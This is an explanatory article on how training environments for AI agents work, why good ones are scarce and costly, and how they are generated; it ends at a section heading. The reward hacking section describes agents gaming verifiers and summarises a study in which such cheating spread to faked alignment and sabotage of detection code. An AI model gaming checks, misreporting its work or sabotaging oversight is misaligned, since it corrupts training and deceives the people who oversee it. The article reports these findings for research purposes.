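# Training environments for AI agents: why they are scarce and how they are generated

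## What a training environment is

A training environment for an AI agent is software in which a language model practises multi-step work. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool or running a command, and reading what comes back. The environment consists of the records and files the agent works with, the actions it is allowed to take, and the rules that determine what each action changes and what reply it produces. A program called a verifier or grader scores the result, and a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model.

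Earlier training of language models mostly did not use environments. A model can learn to answer exam questions from a fixed list of them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the older kind of reinforcement learning for language models as a single-step process, in which the model receives a prompt and gives one response, and then the episode ends. An agent's work has many steps, and the right next step depends on what the previous one did, so training an agent requires an environment that works out the result of each step.

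In one ordinary office task, an online shop has charged a customer twice for an $80 order, and the monthly sales spreadsheet counts the order at $160. The agent is told to refund the extra charge and correct the spreadsheet. It has to look up the order, confirm that the second charge is a duplicate, refund only one charge, find the order's row in the spreadsheet, change 160 to 80, and check that the monthly total has changed to match.

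### The training loop

Reinforcement learning uses attempts at such a task to change the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek does this. The current model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which produces a record of actions and replies called a trajectory. The training system scores the trajectory using evidence such as test results, a program's exit code or a check written for that task. The learning algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

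### The formal definition

Researchers usually write an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, use the tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩, whose main parts look like this:

| Part | Symbol | In plain words | In the refund task |
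|---|---|---|---|
| States | S | Every condition the environment can be in | The order and payment records, the contents of the spreadsheet, the programs now open |
| Actions | A | What the agent may do | Look up an order, issue a refund, edit a cell, write to the customer |
| Transitions | P(s′ \| s, a) | How likely an action a is to turn state s into state s′ | Issuing a refund adds an $80 refund to the payment records |
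| Observations | Ω, with function O | What the agent gets to see after acting | The text of the order record, an error message, the visible rows of the sheet |
| Reward | R(s, a) | The score | 1 if the customer has one charge back and the sheet is right, otherwise 0 |

The remaining symbol, γ, is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Agent training often gives only one score, at the end of the rollout, and the aim is then to earn that score.

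In practice, partial observability matters more than the discount. The agent never sees the state directly. It cannot know about the double charge until it has looked up the order, and it still needs the amount twenty actions later. So it chooses each action based on the whole history of what it has done and seen. Li and colleagues write this as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action at time t given the history up to then. In a language-model agent, the model serves as the policy.

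The line between environment and task is partly a matter of convention. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) treats the actions and transitions as part of the environment, and the reward and starting state as part of the task. This division is convenient because the same simulated shop can then be used for tasks involving a refund, an exchange or a cancelled order without any change to its code.

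*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the symbols correspond to parts of working software. A small SQL database holds the state. The actions are calls to Python tools, and the observations are what the tools return. The transition happens when a tool runs and reads or writes the database. Verification code compares the database before and after the rollout, which helps determine the reward. The agent calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Training code typically needs two commands: reset(), which starts a new episode, and step(action), which carries out one action and returns an observation and a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this interface to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that standardised it for simulated control tasks.

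*ClawEnvKit* (2026) notes that the builder only has to supply the contents of a few mock databases, even though the state space is effectively infinite from the agent's side. An agent that reads emails and documents can meet practically any text.

One more piece of software sits between model and environment. The harness passes observations to the model, runs its tool calls, manages how much of the history it can see, and decides when to stop. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cowork-Gym*, treat the harness as an ingredient separate from both model and environment, because the same environment can produce different trajectories under different harnesses. The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters with only the three most recent turns of history in view. On τ²-bench, a test built around customer service, it solved 22.6% of tasks when the test used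 the same short history and 9.4% when the test restored the full one. (A model they trained on full histories scored about 16% either way.)

### Learning by comparing rollouts

A raw score is not much to learn from. A success means little on a task that the model nearly always completes and a great deal on one it nearly always fails, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the agent, which learns to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i, with score rᵢ, is

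Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean score of the group and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model, by clipping the change in each token's probability (a token is a word or piece of a word) and penalising drift away from a reference copy.

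Suppose the agent tries the refund task four times. In one rollout it does everything right and scores 1. The other three rollouts score 0. In one it refunds both charges, in another it refunds the correct amount but never opens the spreadsheet, and in the last it looks up the order and stops.

- The mean is μ = 1/4 = 0.25.
- The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, which add up to 0.75.
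- Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives σ = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.
- The success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

(This follows Li and colleagues' survey, which divides by the number of rollouts when computing σ. Code that divides by one fewer gets 1.5 and −0.5.) Rarer successes get larger advantages. For example, one success among sixteen rollouts gets about 3.87.

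Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. In the rollout that refunded correctly but forgot the spreadsheet, the correct refund call gets −0.58 like everything else. Partial scores reduce this problem somewhat. Wang and colleagues give 0.1 for a partly completed task. If that rollout earned 0.1 instead of 0, its advantage would be about −0.42, compared with −0.65 for the two worse rollouts. The update would still make its actions less likely, but less strongly.

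If all four rollouts fail, the mean is 0 and every score equals it, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and all four advantages are exactly 0. Four successes also give advantages of 0. In both cases, the computer has run four full rollouts, but their scores contribute nothing to the model's update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups and notes that they occur most often on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the current model.

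A common remedy is to discard silent groups. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this as dynamic sampling, in which the system keeps drawing tasks and running rollouts until the batch contains only groups with mixed scores. The discarded rollouts still use computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts a related procedure needs, in which the agent repeats one task until it has at least one success and one failure. With success probability p, that takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is about 10 at a 10% success rate and about 100 at 1%.

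This is a serious problem for long tasks because each extra step is another chance to fail. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, 24% to 28% of tasks, depending on the model, never produced a success. Under pass-or-fail scoring, these tasks would have used computing time without contributing to training.

When every rollout in a group fails, plain GRPO learns nothing from them, but they still contain information that the score leaves out. *ECHO* (2026) trains the agent to predict the terminal's output as well as to earn reward, so even a failed attempt teaches it how the terminal responds to commands. On internal tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way without expert demonstrations matched one that started from about 15,000 demonstrations and was then trained with GRPO. On a public benchmark of terminal tasks, it closed only about half of the gap that the demonstrations made.

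### Learning from recordings

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids silent groups because it does not depend on the agent ever succeeding by itself. It trains the model to reproduce recorded good trajectories, often those of a stronger teacher model. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which training penalises only wrong predictions of the agent's actions and the environment's replies serve as context. A recording of the refund task would contain each action and its reply, from the order lookup through the refund call to the corrected total. At each point, the model learns to produce the next recorded action.

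Training on recordings requires only a file of text, with no environment at training time. However, somebody must have produced the recordings in an environment or had a model make them up.

The weakness of a recording is that it does not react to what the model does. Li and colleagues call this an open loop, as opposed to the closed loop of an environment that responds to each action. If the half-trained model would refund $800 instead of $80, the recording does not include what happens next, and flawless demonstrations contain no examples of noticing and repairing the mistake. Small early errors then compound over a long task. In an environment, the agent makes its own mistakes and experiences the consequences, which is the main argument for the extra work of using one.

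The two methods work well in sequence, and many teams use SFT to raise the success rate above zero before reinforcement learning starts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which covers a system for command-line agents, describes SFT on more than 290 billion tokens as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) takes an approach between the two. It trains agents on the results of their own exploratory actions, without any reward, and reports improvement over pure imitation. This approach needs no verifier, but it still needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions.

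### Resets and parallel copies

GRPO's arithmetic works only if all the rollouts in a group attempt the same task. If the first rollout's refund stays in the records, the second rollout has no extra charge to refund, and the difference in score no longer reflects a difference in behavior. So each rollout needs its own copy of the starting state. *IQuest-Q1* adds that the harness and evaluator version must stay fixed across the group for the same reason. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, starts every trial in a fresh sandbox, an isolated space whose contents other trials cannot access.

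Training runs many copies of environments in parallel, because running them one after another would leave the expensive processors that train the model idle. Wang and colleagues used 64 tasks per training step with 16 rollouts each, which required 1,024 separate environments at a time. Over 96 steps, the most they ran, that comes to nearly 100,000 rollouts for one fairly small experiment. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues report that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and that one unit of their platform has run about 380,000 at once.

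Live services are unsuitable for training agents. A real refund moves real money, no reset command can undo it, and a payment company is unlikely to allow a thousand practice runs at once. The builder therefore has to use a substitute, and substitutes differ in how much of the real environment they reproduce.

### One task in three kinds of environment

The lightest substitute for a training environment is a tool-calling simulator, which only answers tool calls, usually by having a language model make up each reply. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) built one called Simia around OpenAI's o4-mini. The simulating model's prompt contains descriptions of the tools, the expected reply format, the interaction so far and one sample trajectory. Simia has no customer records, so when the agent requests a customer's details in one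 example, the model makes up a plausible email address, home address, date of birth and credit card.

In the refund task, such a simulator would return an order with two $80 charges and then, when the agent issues the refund, a confirmation. If the agent later looks up the order again to check, the simulating model writes a new reply. The earlier refund is in the model's prompt, but no stored record forces the new reply to match it, so the reply may still show both charges. A working shop system would not normally produce this contradiction, and an agent that trusts the reply will refund the customer a second time. The same problem can arise with the spreadsheet, since the simulating model can give a total that isn't the sum of the rows it describes.

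An agent can still learn here which tool fits which request, how to fill in the tool's arguments, and when to ask the customer a question. The verifier has only the transcript to check. In Simia, o4-mini reads it and awards 1 or 0. Resetting takes almost no work because the conversation is the only state to restore. Rollouts can be expensive, though, because each step may need another call to a large model. The replies also vary randomly, so two rollouts with identical actions can diverge, which adds noise to the scores that GRPO compares. Wang and colleagues cite invented state changes and the cost of the model calls as their reasons for generating code instead.

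In a database-backed tool environment, the tools are real code that reads and writes a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-copied example, built for testing agents. Its retail shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and its tools are Python functions. The same call on the same database always has the same effect, and a refund to a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. A language model plays the customer, who is less predictable. Once the agent has refunded the duplicate charge, the refund is stored as a row in a table, where every later lookup will find it.

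Yao and colleagues check a rollout by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and looking for required facts in the agent's messages. The agent may take any route to that outcome, and the rollout that refunded both charges fails without anyone having to read it. They acknowledge that the check misses some faults. For example, an agent that issues a return without the customer's consent breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database correct. Resetting the environment means reloading the starting data, which is quick because the databases are small. Those in *Agent World Model* hold about 129 records on average.

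But the environment has no spreadsheet to edit. A builder could add a tool that overwrites the monthly sales figure, but the agent would learn to call it without learning to find the file, notice that the total is a typed number rather than a formula, or leave the neighbouring rows alone. A check that covers only the orders would pass an agent that refunds the charge and falsely reports that it corrected the spreadsheet.

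A full workspace keeps files, running programs, applications and sometimes other people's changes throughout the task. Zou and colleagues, at Alibaba, generate workspaces in which a simulated user can edit the same files as the agent, for instance by replacing a source table after seeing a first analysis. In the refund task, a colleague might insert three late orders at the top of the sheet while the agent is dealing with the payment, which moves the order in row 41 to row 44. If the agent then writes 80 into row 41 from memory, it damages somebody else's entry. To avoid this, it has to read the file again before writing. Of the three environments, only the full workspace lets the agent learn to do so from a file that has really changed.

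The verifier can open the finished spreadsheet and test the corrected cell, the total and the colleague's three rows, then confirm the refund in the payment records. Zou and colleagues combine code checks like these with a language model's judgement of matters such as meaning, and certain serious violations cap the score regardless of the rest of the work. A workspace with more parts also has more details that must match. *CoworkEnv* (2026) requires records of the same customer to agree across every service, because otherwise the agent may fail through no fault of its own. The simulated colleague responds to what the agent does, so rollouts of the same task can differ, which brings back some of the chance variation that database-backed tools had removed.

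Resetting takes the most resources here, because the files, the programs and the colleague's edits must all return to their starting point together. In *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the disk image of one complete desktop is about 24 gigabytes and takes minutes to copy in full. *OSGym* shares the unchanged parts of the disk among copies, which cut the space by 88%, and other savings brought the cost of running each desktop down to $0.20 to $0.30 a day. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also shares the running applications and gives each rollout its own copy of only what it changes, which reduced memory per environment by a factor of 9.2.

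If the agent can edit the spreadsheet with commands, it doesn't need a desktop and can work in a container, an isolated set of files and programs that shares the host machine's operating-system core. Huang and colleagues fit up to 3,200 containers on one machine, compared with 800 of the small virtual machines they use when a task needs stronger isolation.

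## Hand-built environments and why good ones are scarce

A simulated desktop can run for $0.20 a day, but somebody has to supply the applications, records, tasks and checks inside it. Until recently, people did most of this work, with engineers writing working copies of online shops and office programs and specialists writing the tasks. The large AI labs buy much of this from other companies under unpublished contracts, so outsiders know about the trade mainly from interviews and press reports.

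### What labs pay

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. The respondents worked at startups that sell environments, at the leading labs, and at "neolabs" (newer and smaller model developers). Barber and Denain quote them anonymously and do not explain how they chose them.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn prices in a closed market. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, which makes that figure somewhat more credible. But eighteen interviewees, chosen without explanation, can't establish an average price or the size of the market, and the sellers among them benefit if buyers believe that good tasks are expensive. Sellers also don't always know how customers use their environments. One founder found it hard to say how much of the use was for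 reinforcement learning and how much was for recording good trajectories.

| What a lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six to seven figures a quarter |

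The website price comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these replicas for its ChatGPT Agent, which at that price comes to $2 million per hundred. The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. Kourabi and Patel also note that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-hosting site GitHub. Buying that many at the interview prices would cost between $5 million and $49 million.

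Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and even that sum is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Training on a task costs money too. The figure of about $2,400 per task comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published by Mechanize, a company that sells environments. The arithmetic is short:

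- One rollout of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 rollouts costs $480.
- Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

The 500,000 tokens were a projection for a year ahead. In August 2025 the typical length was nearer 100,000, which brings the total to $480. The $15 is the retail price of output from xAI's Grok 4, and a lab's own costs are lower. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that rollouts cost $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replying on Redwood Research's blog thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because a run might need 10,000 rollouts. But that reader seems to have counted the rollouts of a whole training run, which are normally spread over many tasks.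 The $2,400 seems plausible for long tasks at a leading lab.

Erdil and colleagues use it to argue that a lab which spends thousands of dollars training on a task would be foolish to pay only $100 for the task itself. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and would move away from automatically generated tasks towards ones that full-time experts spend months crafting. About five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees were still mostly quoting $200 to $2,000. The argument also assumes that cheap tasks are bad, which people who generate environments with models dispute.

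In July 2026, Mercor, which hires out specialists to write training data, bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, justified the deal by saying that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves" (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The same week, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated firms with code, support tickets and email, had raised $40 million.

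Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, was taking in tens of millions of dollars a year by October, according to its chief executive, Jerry Wu, in Shao's *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (2026). Wu said its paying customers included four of the five top closed-model labs in the United States. The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), but nobody has separated out the share that goes to environments.

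### Why the real service will not do

Labs pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack because agents can't practise on the real one. Agents can't practise issuing real refunds either, and even harmless tasks can be slow and expensive on live services at the scale of training. For *Agent World Model*, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 rollouts at once. If each rollout made 50 calls to a live service that accepted one call per second in total, the 51,200 calls in a single training step would take about 14 hours. At one cent per call, the 96 steps of their longest run would cost about $49,000 in fees alone.

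A live service also changes while the task is in use. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, an agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb. On the real site, another guest may book that flat an hour later, making the verifier's stored answer wrong. In the copy, the listing stays available for every rollout.

Owners of popular services often don't want traffic from AI agents. Amazon has blocked most of them and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel add that Google has tightened the limits on scraping products such as Gmail, which makes even a copy harder to build. Google has an advantage because it already owns Sheets, Docs and Drive. Other labs have formed partnerships with software companies, for example OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help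 build environments, though the terms are not public.

### Few benchmarks and many bad copies

Researchers without that kind of money have often trained agents on benchmarks, which are public tests built to measure them. Benchmarks have carefully built tools and verifiers but very little variety. τ²-bench contains three environments: an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An agent that trains only on these can learn the shop's return policy and the names of its tools without learning how to cope with an unfamiliar business. Once an agent has trained on a benchmark, its score also no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

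Counting environments can be misleading because some support many more tasks than others. Barber and Denain report that a spreadsheet clone may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, since preparing another repository is relatively cheap. A lab that wants to cover many kinds of software needs a separate replica for each.

Many replicas exist, but their quality is a problem. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026, almost all of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful" (to vibe code is to have a model write software and accept it without much checking). The complaint shows that buyers worry about bad replicas, but nobody interviewed gave a measurement of how common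 they are.

Bugs matter so much because they can make training penalize correct actions. Suppose four rollouts of the refund task all do the right thing, but in one of them the payment page crashes and the verifier returns 0. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. GRPO then gives the rollout that crashed an advantage of −1.73, so the training step strongly discourages the correct actions it contains.

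Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes this problem in a project on painting with code. When the software that rendered a picture timed out, or the scoring program was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, as if the model had painted badly. Sergio Paniego, who ran the project, changed the code to return no score in those cases and left the affected attempts out of the comparison. This fix works only when the environment detects its own failure, so a replica whose refund button does nothing and reports no error will still produce zeros.

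### Experts and the people who check them

Designing good tasks takes someone who knows the work. Engineers can build an accounting program, but an accountant has to decide what makes a sensible assignment, which mistakes matter and what the finished file should contain. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them, usually on contracts of at least three months.

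Shao describes a Halluminate task in which an agent must mark up changes to a contract using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and four meeting notes. The deal terms change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave alone the provisions that were meant to stay. Writing such a task is laborious because all the documents must agree, except where they deliberately conflict, and the writer must work out the one set of changes that a competent professional would accept. Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark has 88 tasks of this general kind, which practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

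Finding experts is apparently the easier part. Mercor has more than five million in its network. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck was managing experts and checking their work, and one founder said this difficulty was what limited the company's revenue. Contractors may hand the job to a language model, which defeats the purpose of paying an expert. Catching this requires someone who understands both the profession and the ways current models fail. A neolab researcher suggested that a very heavy user of coding agents may judge this better than an AI researcher would. Such people are hard to hire in large numbers, so the supply of good tasks grows more slowly than the budget.

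### The difficulty band

Even a bug-free task is useless for training a model if the model's rollouts all fail or all succeed, because comparing them provides no training signal. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

These two requirements are close to each other, though not identical. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, then all n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

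1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts has about a 73% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), so about 27% of such groups would contain none.

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |

A lab with enough computing power can usefully train agents on harder tasks than an academic group can, because it can run more rollouts per task. With 16 rollouts per task, the number Wang and colleagues used, a task the agent solves 2% of the time produces a usable comparison between successful and failed attempts only about one time in four.

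Complete failure is also ambiguous. The task may be hard, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the instruction contradicts the verifier. A builder needs 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a task the model solves 2% of the time. At Greenblatt's prices that costs between $15 and $149, and at Mechanize's $7.50 a rollout it costs more than $1,100, which is as much as many tasks sell for. The alternative is to pay a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero needs this kind of blind solution before anyone can trust it.

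An interviewee suggested discarding a task as too easy once the model's pass rate reaches around 70%. At that rate, a group of 64 rollouts will almost always contain both successes and failures, so the model can still learn by comparing them. But it has little left to learn from the task, and the computing time is more useful on a harder one.

The band moves as the model improves. Some tasks that start at 0% become learnable after a few training steps, which is why one interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%. Other tasks become too easy and drop out. Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to stay useful to the leading models. If that is right, environments would need to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Wu has an interest in this estimate because he sells the replacements, but the need for increasing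 complexity follows from how the training works.

A builder can sometimes change a task's difficulty by rewording its instructions instead of building a new environment. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, the data company Turing built a set of calendar tasks in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named the exact calendar identifiers. Success fell to about 40% when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language. Such rewording can move a task into the target difficulty band, provided that the instruction still has only one correct reading.

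### Reward hacking

A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the environment instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the refund example, a verifier that checks only the monthly total would pass an agent that types the correct total over the formula and leaves the wrong order value in its row. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Their examples included models that searched for a published solution and models that looked through a code repository's later history, which already contained the fix.

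Such flaws do more harm in training than in a test. A loophole in a test makes a few scores wrong, but reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that scores well more frequent. Hard tasks are especially vulnerable. If 63 honest rollouts fail and one rollout passes by cheating, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of √63 ≈ 7.9 and each honest attempt about −0.13. The strongest training signal from that group then favours cheating, but a builder who looks only at the 1.6% pass rate would think the task was promising.

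A more elaborate grader may not help. The Agentic AI Foundation's article describes an environment in which a model writes code to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Structural checks rewarded shapes that resembled a bicycle even though the model had not learned to draw the bird. The developers added a second model to judge the picture, but its scores gave the first model too little to learn from. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Barber and Denain add that robustness remained a top priority even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

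Wasted computing time is one problem caused by a bad verifier. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found another in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, in some runs through extra training on documents written for the purpose and in others through the prompt. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They chose environments with known flaws that let a program appear to pass its tests without solving the problem.

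The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests of quite different behaviour, in ways the training had not directly rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while its private reasoning showed otherwise. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

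Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but much of its bad behaviour remained in agent tasks. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers think the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being the sort of system that does harmful things, and that the permission breaks this association.

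The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments that were vulnerable to them, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often production models go wrong. The experiment shows that the harm from a flawed verifier can spread well beyond the task it was meant to score. For someone buying thousands of tasks, an exploitable task is therefore worse than a broken one, because a model simply learns nothing from a broken task.

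### Attempts to pool the supply

Exclusive contracts keep many environments inside a single lab, and several labs may pay for copies of the same website. Prime Intellect, a startup that provides computing power and training tools, runs a public collection called the Environments Hub. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's staff describe the hub as a community approach to one part of a product that also includes training frameworks and secure sandboxes. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer conference, Prime Intellect's Will Brown said that sharing tools and experiments lets more people do research because they don't have to repeat the groundwork.

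Prime Intellect also offers bounties for adding environments. Barber and Denain list some of the subjects, including existing benchmarks, tools that agents reach through MCP, textbook questions and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Many of these are useful for research, but repackaging a well-known benchmark does not increase the total supply of tasks.

An environment written for one training system often needs new connecting code before another can use it. OpenEnv, an open-source project, addresses this with a common set of commands: the usual reset() and step(), plus state(), which retrieves information about the episode. The environment runs on a server that its builder can package and publish. It may also offer its tools through MCP, so that agents outside the training system can call them. In October 2026 the project's maintainers announced that they were joining the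 Agentic AI Foundation.

This saves engineering work unrelated to the task. The maintainers say that each environment still defines its own behaviour and scoring, so packaging a buggy shop with a weak verifier fixes neither the bugs nor the verifier. Commercial incentives also discourage sharing. Labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks, and a seller who gives a task away loses that premium. The solution to a public task may also be public, in which case a model can find it by searching or may have memorised it already.

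### How much better environments would matter

Everyone in this market has a reason to say that a lack of good environments is the main obstacle to better AI, but evidence from 2024 and 2025 partly supports the claim. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that about 18 months of improvement therefore came from later stages of training. They also believe that purchased environments contributed a lot to two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. However, computing power and training methods also improved during this period, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the progress came from environments.

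In September 2025 Greenblatt disputed a stronger claim, made by some people, that labs had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with very poor environments and that capabilities would jump above their usual trend once labs obtained good ones. Greenblatt agreed that environments mattered and would improve, but thought the trend already included these improvements. Labs had been acquiring better environments through late 2024 and 2025, and this had produced a substantial part of the progress that people were extrapolating. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and it would slow down without more of them.

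One answer is that labs had only just begun to take quality seriously, so the trend could not yet reflect the benefit. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would have to be diverted from other projects that were probably almost as valuable. Labs shift their priorities all the time, and the trend already reflects those shifts. Progress would jump above the trend only if environments were both neglected and far more productive than everything else, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence that they were both.

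Money did not seem to be the limit. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend perhaps $30 billion in 2025, so a twentieth of its budget would exceed $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. But Greenblatt doubted that a lab could quickly spend that much on good environments, because the industry for buying them was not mature, unlike the one for buying computing power.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that a trend can account for everything when the companies are short of people and of chances to test ideas. This seems to be the best objection, and it later gained some support from Barber and Denain, whose interviews also showed that skilled supervision was scarcer than money. But the same shortage makes a sudden jump less likely, because a lab that cannot supervise enough task writers will improve its environments gradually. Another commenter, Vladimir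 Nesov, argued that labs might not do this newer kind of training well until 2026 or 2027, because competitors had needed about a year and a half or more to match OpenAI's earlier chatbots.

Another commenter doubted that revenue would jump but described how it could. Engineers need time to connect models to programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop, and finishing that work could suddenly make models much more useful to businesses. Greenblatt conceded that revenue trends are less dependable than capability trends. A model can become more valuable to an accounting firm by learning the firm's software without becoming much better at anything else.

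Each attempt can also teach a model only a limited amount. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model learning to predict text learns from every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may use thousands or millions of tokens before the result arrives. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and at a 2% pass rate it carries about 0.14 bits on average. Better environments can raise that by keeping tasks in the useful range of difficulty and giving reliable partial scores, but each rollout of a long task still uses a lot of compute for little information.

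The objection most relevant to generated environments is that models might soon build them with little help, train on them, and get better at building the next ones. Greenblatt accepted that this loop could speed up progress but expected it to start gradually, with models first helping people build mediocre environments. A high-quality environment of a new kind might take engineers a few days, so a model would need to finish day-long tasks at least 80% of the time to build one mostly alone. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that this was about three years away. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked why the post gave the loop so little weight when Greenblatt also expected substantial gains from automating environment construction.

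Part of that automation came sooner. By 2026 *Agent World Model* was generating complete environments, although their databases were small and the agent had no files or running programs to manage. A copy of Slack that a lab would pay $300,000 for is a much larger piece of software, and a model that builds one also has to deal with bugs, set the right difficulty and write a correct verifier.

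## Language models that imitate tools

A tool-calling simulator avoids most of this building work, because nobody has to write the shop, the payment service or the database behind them. But each reply requires a model call and may contradict earlier ones. Simia, which Li and colleagues developed at Microsoft and two American universities, is a good system to examine closely because its prompts are public.

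### How Simia answers a tool call

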